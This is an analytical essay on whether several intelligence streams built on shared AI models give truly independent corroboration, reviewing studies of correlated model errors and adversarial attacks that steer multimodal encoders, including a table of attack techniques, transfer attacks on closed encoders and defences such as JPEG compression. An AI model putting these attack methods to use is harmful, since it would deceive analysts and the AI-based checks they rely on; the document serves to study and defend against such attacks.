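$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

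Suppose half of all empty valleys contain farms and half contain quarries. Method A raises false alarms at 9% of the farms and 1% of the quarries, and method B does the reverse, so each averages 5%. Two streams that both use A are wrong together in 0.41% of empty valleys, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. If one stream uses A and the other uses B, they are wrong together in 0.09%, which is lower than the rate for independent errors.

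Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on negative covariance in a real system. The one data set they cite that shows it came from a rather contrived experiment. They argue more modestly that if methods A and B are equally reliable on average, any difference in where they tend to fail helps a mixed pair that causes harm only when both programs fail. But if B is much less reliable than A, the mixed pair can be worse than two programs made with A.

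They also discuss safety systems that measure different physical quantities, which is the closest engineering equivalent to running several collection disciplines. They point out that using different sensors reduces the correlation between physical failures but does not guarantee that processing faults will be independent. Engineers have to demonstrate that independence separately.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

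The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

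Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including all 37.

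Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They wrote that it measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

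In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the six-program study had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to prevent correlated failures.

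Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but one of the objections matters more for intelligence than it did for missile software. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that voting gives a wrong result only if the programs fail in a similar way, while Knight and Leveson counted any failures on the same input. They replied that a system that can't produce a majority has also failed, which is right for an interceptor that must either launch or not. In corroboration, only matching errors do harm, so Joseph's narrower count is the relevant one. The 1,255 cases that Knight and Leveson counted are therefore evidence that the programs' failures were dependent, but they don't measure how often the programs agreed on a wrong answer.

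Using several versions can still improve reliability when their errors are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues note that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were worse than some individual programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the particular problem they studied.

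### The experiment again, with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

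More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Programs from different agents and in all three languages made this mistake. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

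Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence in favour of the method. But most of that improvement seems to come from outvoting one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Voting easily suppresses an outlier like that but does much less against the shared mistake. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, hardly fewer than the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile.

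*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader set of 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

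Writing code is very different from interpreting radar images, so these percentages don't carry over to intelligence streams. But they do suggest that building different software on the same model is a weak form of diversity.

### Accidents and attackers

Engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures, by counting how many affected several components at once. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method because such records are scarce for software.

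Testing can fill some of the gap, but it takes a lot of tests. If the three streams' errors were independent, they would raise a joint false alarm in one empty valley in 8,000. To be 99% confident that the true rate is no higher, an agency would have to test the streams on about 37,000 empty valleys and get no joint false alarms. Even then, the result would hold only for valleys like those in the test, and an attacker has a strong incentive to present the streams with something different.

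In Eckhardt and Lee's equation, the joint failure rate is an average over the inputs that occur in use. An attacker who can choose the input can pick one on which joint failure is more likely. In the toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, two programs fail together on 0.37% of random inputs, but 49% of the time on the hardest input. The attacker may also be able to create an adversarial example that is harder still, or plant a weakness in the model beforehand.

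For this reason, a clean record is weak evidence about the chance of an attack. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no failures to count, and whoever planted it would probably save it for an important case. The probability also depends on the defender's behaviour, because an adversary gains more by faking agreement between streams when commanders give that agreement more weight. The 1% used above is a judgement about an adversary's abilities and motives, and two sensible analysts could differ over it by a factor of ten. Yet the result is very sensitive to this estimate. A chance of one in 8,000 would halve the likelihood ratio of 4,096, and one in 1,000 would lower the probability of a site from 98% to 82%.

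Correlated errors also weaken agreement that nothing is there. With independent errors, three streams that find nothing reduce the probability of a missile site from 1% to about 0.01%. If an army with missiles in the valley could hide them from all three streams at once half the time, the probability would fall only to about 0.6%.

Separate models make the attacker's job harder even if each is as easy to fool as a shared one. Suppose an adversary always tries to fake a site in an empty valley, and an attack on any one model has a one in ten chance of success. If each stream has its own model and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability that the site is real after three reports is still about 63%. If all three streams use one model, and a single success is enough to corrupt all of them, the probability is about 5%. It is hard for one attack to corrupt streams with inputs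 as different as a photograph and a radio call.

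## Do models with a common base make the same mistakes unprovoked?

Language models often make the same mistakes without anyone interfering, even when they come from different companies. But nearly all the evidence comes from giving different models the same input, whereas an intelligence service with a shared model would give one model different inputs about the same event. Only a few experiments resemble that setup, and their results differ widely.

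### Sharing data and sharing a backbone

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall. This can happen even when nothing unexpected occurs, and even if the algorithm would be the more accurate choice for any one user alone. The paper calls this reliance an *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop variety, which can let one disease destroy a region's whole harvest. It was written with employers and lenders in mind. For anyone who relies on agreement between systems, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes the danger that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

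Organisations often share only parts of a system, such as the training data or the backbone. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing these parts is enough to make systems fail together. They divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent.

The data experiments used credit and census records, with a separate model trained for each of several tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or had health insurance. In one condition the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other from different people in the same dataset. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same people more often. In some runs, though, the models trained on different people's records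 failed together just as much.

Results for models with a shared base were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on photographs of celebrities, one to spot earrings and the other to spot necklaces. Some pairs used CLIP, a foundation model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The pairs without CLIP failed together more often, contrary to the researchers' expectations, perhaps because both classifiers had picked up the quirks of one narrow dataset, while CLIP had learned from a far larger collection.

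Among the pairs that used CLIP, those that added a simple classifier to the unchanged model had more joint failures than those that retrained it. The same was true of RoBERTa, a text model, although the researchers could compare only groups of people because the text datasets had no individuals in common. If satellite work is similar, two contractors who leave a downloaded encoder unchanged will share more errors than two who retrain it. But building separate models from the same small archive of labelled images could produce more shared errors than either approach.

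### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. This is closer to the right measure for corroboration than joint failure, since two systems can fail in different ways. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face.

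On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance, and every pair of models was above the chance level.

Chance is a rather low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who have never met fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Part of the gap between 33% and 60% therefore comes from the questions, just as an army construction unit could fool three separate intelligence streams in the valley.

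Some of the rest comes from shared developers and architectures. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and a common base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also matched on their errors more often, even after allowing for both factors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models, while having the same developer added only 2 points.

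Two pairs of models on HELM show how hard it can be to tell which models are related. When both were wrong, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which accepts images, and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because the first is based on a related language model. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, but Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between them.

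The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This may be too high, because any oddity in the human rating counts as an error for both models. In a simulation where 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' decisions had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job.

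### Stronger models and models as judges

Accurate models agree more simply because they are right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes this effect:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose both models are right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, the score is about 0.28. The full version uses the probability each model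 gives to every option, so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. An agency that uses a second model to check the first model's reports should expect a similar bias, and would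 learn less from the second model's approval than it might think.

### Newer results

The models in those two studies are now old, but research from 2026 has mostly found the same. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell if statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. The models' judgements were taken from their written answers and their internal activity. In one version of the internal test, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the mixed pairs still accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. In another version, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

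How often two models err together depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. The rate of shared false acceptances ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of model family made little difference compared with everything else that varied.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite statements, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For written answers, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test conditions. The method can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, as it would if it always took the launcher in the valley for a grain silo.

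Errors also coincide when models estimate quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was about 0.65 when measured with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to err in the same direction on each question, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

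*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But that applies to people too, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models' errors were so much more correlated.

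Kohli's nine judges, which together provided about as much information as two independent ones, were all wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction between two texts where there was none.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the reverse of the pattern that Kim and Goel found. It scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a cluster of weaker models had correlations averaging 0.90. However, 62 tasks is a small sample, and models with similar deviation scores don't necessarily make similar mistakes.

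How often models fail together also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 40% of that rate. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models was right. But those questions are multiple-choice, and with 52 models at least one will often be right by luck.

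### Blur, haze and satellite images

All of these results are about language models. The closest evidence for models that interpret satellite images comes from *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025). *REOBench* tested Earth-observation foundation models on six tasks, from classifying scenes to answering questions, using high-resolution aerial and satellite photographs degraded in 12 ordinary ways, including haze, cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The average drop in performance ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 20.

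The same kinds of damage tended to hurt different models. In scene classification, motion blur was the worst of the 12 kinds of damage for 15 of the 16 model versions tested. It reduced the accuracy of one model, SatMAE++, from 91% to 29%, and that of the strongest, GeoRSCLIP, from 97% to 71%. In object detection, a change of scale was worst for seven of eight models. The pattern was weaker when models had to label every pixel. Speckled "salt and pepper" noise was worst for five of eight models, and haze or missing strips of data were worst for the other three.

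So if two agencies run different models on the same blurred photograph of a launcher, both are more likely to be wrong. It is unclear whether they would mistake the launcher for the same thing, because Li and colleagues report average scores, which don't show whether two models mislabelled the same images in the same way. The effect is also limited to imagery.

### One model, several kinds of input

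No published study appears to have measured how often a model draws the same false conclusion from different kinds of evidence about one event, such as a photograph, a recording and a newspaper paragraph. Researchers would need this measurement to find out how a shared model affects corroboration. The closest experiments put the same question to a model in two or more forms.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions about speech. Ultravox passes the audio directly to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The other system uses Whisper to transcribe the speech, then gives the transcript to the same Llama model. When both systems were wrong, they nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

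| Task | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 33% | 96% |
| Common-sense questions | 25% | 85% |
| Recognising emotion in television dialogue | 17% | 68% |

In the news task, 81% of the joint errors occurred even though both systems had recognized the words correctly, so the mistake came later, in the language model they shared. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, both systems classified a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business, when the official answer was science and technology. But systems with the same language model consistently matched on more of their errors than systems with different ones, so ambiguous questions can't be the whole explanation.

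Even then, sharing a language model didn't guarantee that two systems would make the same errors. Another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed only moderately with a transcript-based system built on the same language model. On one task, it agreed more with a system built on a different language model.

Using both pictures and text seems to make mistakes more independent. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models the same problems as text notation and as images, using chess positions, molecules, musical scores and networks. GPT-5 gave the same answer to both forms 62.7% of the time. Two unrelated models with GPT-5's accuracy on each form would agree about 53% of the time, so using the same model for both raised agreement fairly little. Tang and colleagues traced many of the errors to perception, which goes wrong differently in each form. Models split chemical formulas in the wrong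 places when processing them as text, and reported nonexistent connections near crossing lines in network diagrams.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, made the forms more alike by using an ordinary written question, a picture of the same words, and a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose words the model could transcribe perfectly from the picture. The most consistent of 15 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave one answer to all three forms about 90% of the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4 did so only 15% of the time.

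Yet even Phi-4's failures were far from independent. On a set of mathematical word problems, it failed 23.5% of the text versions, 44.2% of the mixed versions and 45.5% of the picture versions. If these failures were independent, it would have failed all three versions of about 4.7% of the problems. It failed all three for 14.1%, a ratio of 3 by Bommasani and colleagues' measure. Some problems are harder than others, which would explain part of this, and a model can fail all three versions without giving the same wrong answer.

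van Sprang and colleagues also found that models were more consistent when they represented matching text and images more similarly inside. That is an awkward result for corroboration. Developers want a model to understand a picture and its description in the same way, and the better they succeed, the less a second form of the same information can serve as a check on the first.

These experiments suggest that errors coincide most when the inputs are already in words before the model makes a mistake. In the valley, the radio call and the newspaper paragraph would both reach a language model as text, or something close to it. If that model has wrongly learned that a certain fuel is used only for missiles, it could misjudge both. That error is less likely to affect a photograph if the model struggles to recognize what the photograph shows. But once the model correctly identifies a fuel tanker,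 the same error could make it misjudge the photograph too.

*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) studied three models that have separate encoders for sound and images but pass both to one language backbone. The test items came from *XModBench* (2025), which found that models were weakest on audio and not reliably consistent across audio, images and text. Cho and Park identified a small part of the backbone's internal activity that carries the answer the model is about to give. When they shifted that activity for only the sound or only the image, the two answers diverged. When they applied the same shift to both, the answers mostly still agreed, although shifts of this kind often changed the answer. The experiment shows that a fault in a common backbone can change both answers together, but because the shifts were deliberate,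 it does not show how often such faults arise on their own.

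## Can one attack on a shared encoder mislead several streams?

Cho and Park changed a model's answers by altering its internal activity, which an outside adversary can rarely reach. But the adversary may be able to alter a picture or a recording before the model processes it. In laboratory experiments, barely visible changes to a picture moved its embedding to almost any point the attacker chose, and systems that used the same encoder for different tasks then made matching mistakes. The same method worked on sounds and thermal images. However, the researchers altered each input separately, and none of these experiments made several streams report the same false event.

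### What counts as a single attack

Suppose the adversary wants imagery, signals and open sources all to indicate a grain depot in the valley, when the site actually holds missiles. At least five different methods could be mistaken for a single technique, and they don't all depend on a shared model.

| Technique | In the valley | What the streams must share |
|---|---|---|
| One altered object | A cover on the launcher deceives the software behind both the camera and the radar | Nothing, though similar models may help |
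| One aim point | The adversary alters a photograph and a recording separately, so that both embeddings land near "grain depot" | An embedding space |
| One method, repeated | The adversary works out a new alteration for each stream's own model | Nothing, but the adversary needs each model or a good substitute |
| One trigger | A planted flaw makes the model report grain whenever a certain sign appears | The tampered model |
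| One misleading message | A false statement or hidden instruction sways the model that writes the reports | The model that writes the reports |

Research on untampered encoders mostly concerns the common aim point and the repeated method. Both require the adversary to alter the material in every stream. If the streams share an encoder, the adversary can prepare all the alterations with one copy of it, but must still get each altered file to the model.

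### Adversarial illusions

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked encoders that place pictures, sounds and text in one embedding space. They defined an adversarial illusion as an altered file that seems much the same to a person but has an embedding that matches an input of another type chosen by the attacker. In one example, they gradually altered a recording of a barking dog until software treated it as a classical concert.

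They measured how closely an encoder matches pairs, such as photographs and their labels, by the average cosine over *n* pairs:

$$\text{align}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x_i),f(y_i)\big)$$

Here *f* stands for whichever of the model's encoders suits the input. In real models, a photograph and its label are much further apart than in the toy example with the launcher. In ImageBind, an open model from Meta, the average similarity was 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels and 0.09 between photographs and random labels. That difference is enough to sort most pictures correctly, but it leaves an attacker plenty of room to produce a closer match than any genuine one.

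For each file *x* and target *y*, Zhang and colleagues looked for an altered file *x′*, within a set distance of the original, that made this quantity as small as possible:

$$1-\cos\big(f(x'),f(y)\big)$$

A cosine closer to 1 means that two embeddings match more closely. When each pixel could change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, the average cosine between the embeddings of altered photographs and their false labels reached 0.96. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance between altered photographs and their false labels was about a quarter of the distance between unaltered photographs and their true labels.

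The table below gives the results for ImageBind when the attacker had full access to the model. Each test used 100 examples, with targets picked at random.

| Input and task | Unaltered files matched to the right answer | Altered files matched to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: name the object | 67% | 100% |
| Sounds: name the sound | 23% | 100% |
| Sounds: find the caption | 13% | 99% |
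| Heat images: person or street | 68% | 100% |

AudioCLIP, another open model for pictures, sound and text, resisted the attack no better. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on its versions of the photograph and sound tests. Even when the attack could change pixels by only one brightness level, it succeeded on photographs 93% of the time against ImageBind and 90% against AudioCLIP.

ImageBind thus gave the attacker's chosen answers more reliably than it gave the right answers on unaltered inputs, partly because it was poor at the ordinary tasks, especially with sounds. An intelligence agency would presumably use a more accurate model. The thermal-image test had only two possible answers. For sounds, the attack altered the spectrogram that ImageBind takes as input. An adversary in the field would have to make a noise that still produced the intended spectrogram after someone else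 recorded it.

### Why unknown tasks go wrong too

The quantity that the attacker minimises doesn't refer to any task. If *h* is a task model on top of the encoder, and it doesn't react sharply to small changes in the embedding, then

$$h(f(x'))\approx h(f(y))$$

whatever *h* does. The attacker need not know that the task exists, and somebody could even build it after the attack. The software under attack doesn't have to accept text either, although the attacker used text to choose the target.

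Zhang and colleagues checked this with a program that generates images from embeddings. An image classifier found the attacker's object in 64% of the images generated from altered photographs, but found the correct object in only 42% of those generated from unaltered ones. In another test, they altered thermal images so that their embeddings would match the phrase "A criminal with a gun", then had a language model describe them. About two thirds of the descriptions contained something unsafe, while none of the descriptions of unaltered images did.

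In the valley, a vehicle detector, a site classifier and an image search could all use the same encoder. If somebody altered the photograph so that the encoder matched it to "grain depot", the detector might find no launcher, the classifier might report agriculture, and the search might list the photograph among other depots. These errors would support one another, and an analyst might not notice that they all came from one photograph.

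A forged photograph can also seem like far better evidence than a genuine one if people treat closeness in a shared embedding space as a measure of agreement. A search for "missile launcher" would rank a forgery with a cosine of 0.96 to those words above a genuine photograph with 0.29. Such an abnormally high score might reveal the forgery, but an attack can succeed with a lower one. In a different version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as the false label scored highest, at an average cosine of 0.26, slightly lower than for genuine pairs.

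The researchers gave each file its own random target, so they never aimed a photograph and a recording at the same words. Since both kinds of file reached arbitrary targets nearly every time, an attacker with full access to ImageBind could probably aim both at the same words. That is an inference from separate tests, though, and a cosine near 1 doesn't guarantee that two finished reports will agree.

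### Attacks on a model the attacker doesn't have

An agency would normally keep its encoder from adversaries, but it may have built that encoder from a public one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether image alterations prepared on OpenCLIP, a family of open-source versions of CLIP, would also mislead other models. Alterations prepared on one OpenCLIP model worked on 100% of images for ImageBind, which has a similar architecture and started from a CLIP image encoder, but on only 1% for AudioCLIP, which uses an older architecture. Preparing each alteration on two OpenCLIP models at once, one of each architecture, raised success on AudioCLIP to 90% and kept it at 100% on ImageBind.

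The 90% figure applies only to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP that was still close to the original CLIP. None of the alterations transferred to the final version. The shared origin seems to have helped the attacker only while AudioCLIP had not changed much from CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, Amazon's closed commercial encoder. Only 3% of the alterations prepared on open models worked on Titan directly. They then refined each alteration by submitting images to Titan and measuring the embeddings it returned, which raised the success rate to 42%. This took about 18,000 submissions per image on average, at a cost of roughly one dollar. Without the open-model alterations as a starting point, the success rate was 30%.

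A foreign intelligence service can easily afford a dollar per image. Making the submissions could be harder, because outsiders can't query an encoder on a classified network. But if the same company also sells the encoder to the public, the adversary can practise on the commercial version.

### From any wrong answer to a chosen one

Early attacks that did not depend on the downstream task aimed only to make one alteration work on many pictures. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvEncoder, which uses a single alteration to make models built on an encoder misread many different pictures. The alteration can be faint noise over the whole picture or a small visible patch. The attacker has the public encoder but knows neither its training data nor what anybody has built on it.

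AdvEncoder adds noise that pushes each picture's embedding away from its normal position, without choosing where it ends up. Zhou and colleagues tried it on encoders made with 14 different training methods. In one set of tests, when the attacker's practice pictures and the task's pictures both came from the CIFAR10 collection, the noise succeeded on 57% to 94% of pictures, depending on the encoder. When the task used a different collection, STL10, it succeeded on 30% to 72%.

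An attack that doesn't aim for a particular wrong label is poorly suited to inventing a missile site, because the streams would have to make the same mistake by chance. But it could be enough to hide a real one, because any wrong label would keep a stream from reporting a launcher. Three streams that each mistook the launcher for something different would still agree that there was no launcher. The altered pictures may not scatter much either. In Zhou and colleagues' plots, they clustered together, away from the normal pictures.

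*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) added a target to this kind of attack. The attacker picks one picture, called the threat image, and alters other pictures so that their embeddings match its embedding. The attacker doesn't need to know the labels used in any task. If the threat image shows a grain silo, one task may label an altered picture of a launcher "agriculture" and another may label it "no military activity", because each treats the picture as it would treat one of the silo.

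The tests covered ten encoders and three collections of ordinary photographs, each with ten categories. When the task's builder left the encoder unchanged, the attack's average success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%, depending on which collections the attacker and the builder had used. It was lowest when the attacker had practised on CIFAR10 and the task was to sort animals. On search tasks, the averages ranged from 80% to nearly 100%. Against CLIP, the attack had a success rate of at least 68% in every combination of collections.

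Builders often train the encoder further, together with their own task. Lei and colleagues tested six encoders and found that attacks prepared on the public copy mostly still worked after this training. Average success was 84% for one encoder and above 99% for the other five. They explain that the encoders had already settled during their original training, so the further training hardly changed them.

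That explanation also fits the contrasting result with AudioCLIP, where extensive retraining on sound and video made alterations prepared on related models ineffective. An agency that downloads an encoder and adapts it lightly should probably assume that attacks on the public version will also work on its own. An agency that retrains the encoder at length on radar or infrared data may be safer. But neither experiment used such data, and Lei and colleagues retrained their encoders on only one collection of everyday photographs.

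The targeted attack is harder to use in practice because every picture needs its own alteration. When Lei and colleagues used the same alteration for all pictures, average success fell from almost 100% to 9%, 35% or 76%, depending on the task. An adversary can easily alter each photograph it posts online separately. To alter a photograph from an American satellite, it would have to get into the system that carries the image or find a way to produce the right pixels from the ground.

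### GeoThreat and overhead images

Everyday photographs of animals and vehicles are a weak guide to satellite work, where the objects are small and the surroundings matter. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) presents a targeted attack designed for overhead images. The attack alters a picture to match a target picture both as a whole and in local detail, using five versions of CLIP as substitutes for the models under attack.

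The researchers assembled 500 pairs of pictures from two collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU, each pair showing two different kinds of land. They altered one picture and asked a model to describe it in one sentence. The other picture was the target. The attack counted as successful if another language model scored the description above 0.5 for similarity to the first model's description of the target. Each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels, as in most of the tests on adversarial illusions.

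| Model describing the picture | UCM pictures steered towards SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU pictures steered towards UCM |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 71% |
| GeoChat | 72% | 75% |
| TeoChat | 71% | 73% |

Without alterations, the success rate was zero for every model. GeoChat and TeoChat specialise in overhead images but were still misled. In one example, an altered picture of a residential area led models to describe a parking lot full of cars. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, was the hardest to steer, and the study did not include OpenAI's larger or newer models. Even so, GeoThreat did much better on GPT-5-mini than an earlier method, AttackVLM, which succeeded on only 9% and 18% of pictures using the same five substitutes.

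When Fu and colleagues steered SIRI-WHU pictures towards UCM, 71% of the alterations worked on GPT-5-mini and 75% on GeoChat. They don't report how many worked on both models, but it must be at least 45%. Two offices that checked the same altered picture with those two models would therefore often have agreed on a wrong answer. Using a second model, even one from a different developer, is not a complete defence against an altered picture.

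The false descriptions only had to roughly match the intended ones, though. A similarity score above 0.5 may be enough for two reports to both describe a parking lot, but not for them to give the same number of vehicles. Fu and colleagues also tested no defences. They fed altered digital images of 224 by 224 pixels directly to the models, without passing them through the atmosphere or a satellite camera.

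### Cleaning the picture before the encoder sees it

A simple defence is to compress every picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail and tends to destroy the alteration. When Zhang and colleagues added this step, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5% against ImageBind and from 100% to 27% against AudioCLIP. But when they accounted for compression in preparing the alterations, the rates rose to 88% and 94%. The same alterations weakened another defence, which compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly blurred, flipped or rotated copies and flags the picture if they differ too much.

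So a defence that stops existing attacks has passed only the easier test. An adversary who learns of the defence will prepare for it.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) goes further than compression by passing each picture through a variational autoencoder, a model that summarises a picture in a few numbers and redraws it with some random variation. The system makes ten redrawn versions, runs the task on each and takes the most common answer. Redrawing is meant to keep the launcher but remove the alteration, and the vote is meant to discard mistakes that appear in only a few versions.

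They tested the defence on altered photographs that Zhang and colleagues had released, using ImageBind and the program that draws pictures from embeddings. The attacker's object appeared in 62% of the new pictures without the defence and in none with it. With the defence, the attacker's object was among the classifier's five best guesses for only 2% of the pictures. The classifier's best guess was the correct object for 43%, about the same as for unaltered photographs without the defence. The ten redrawings added little to the running time.

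Plain JPEG compression also reduced the attacker's success to 0% and 2% in this test, but it recovered the correct object only 25% of the time. Since JPEG had already failed against a prepared attacker, the near-zero success rate doesn't by itself show that the new defence is stronger.

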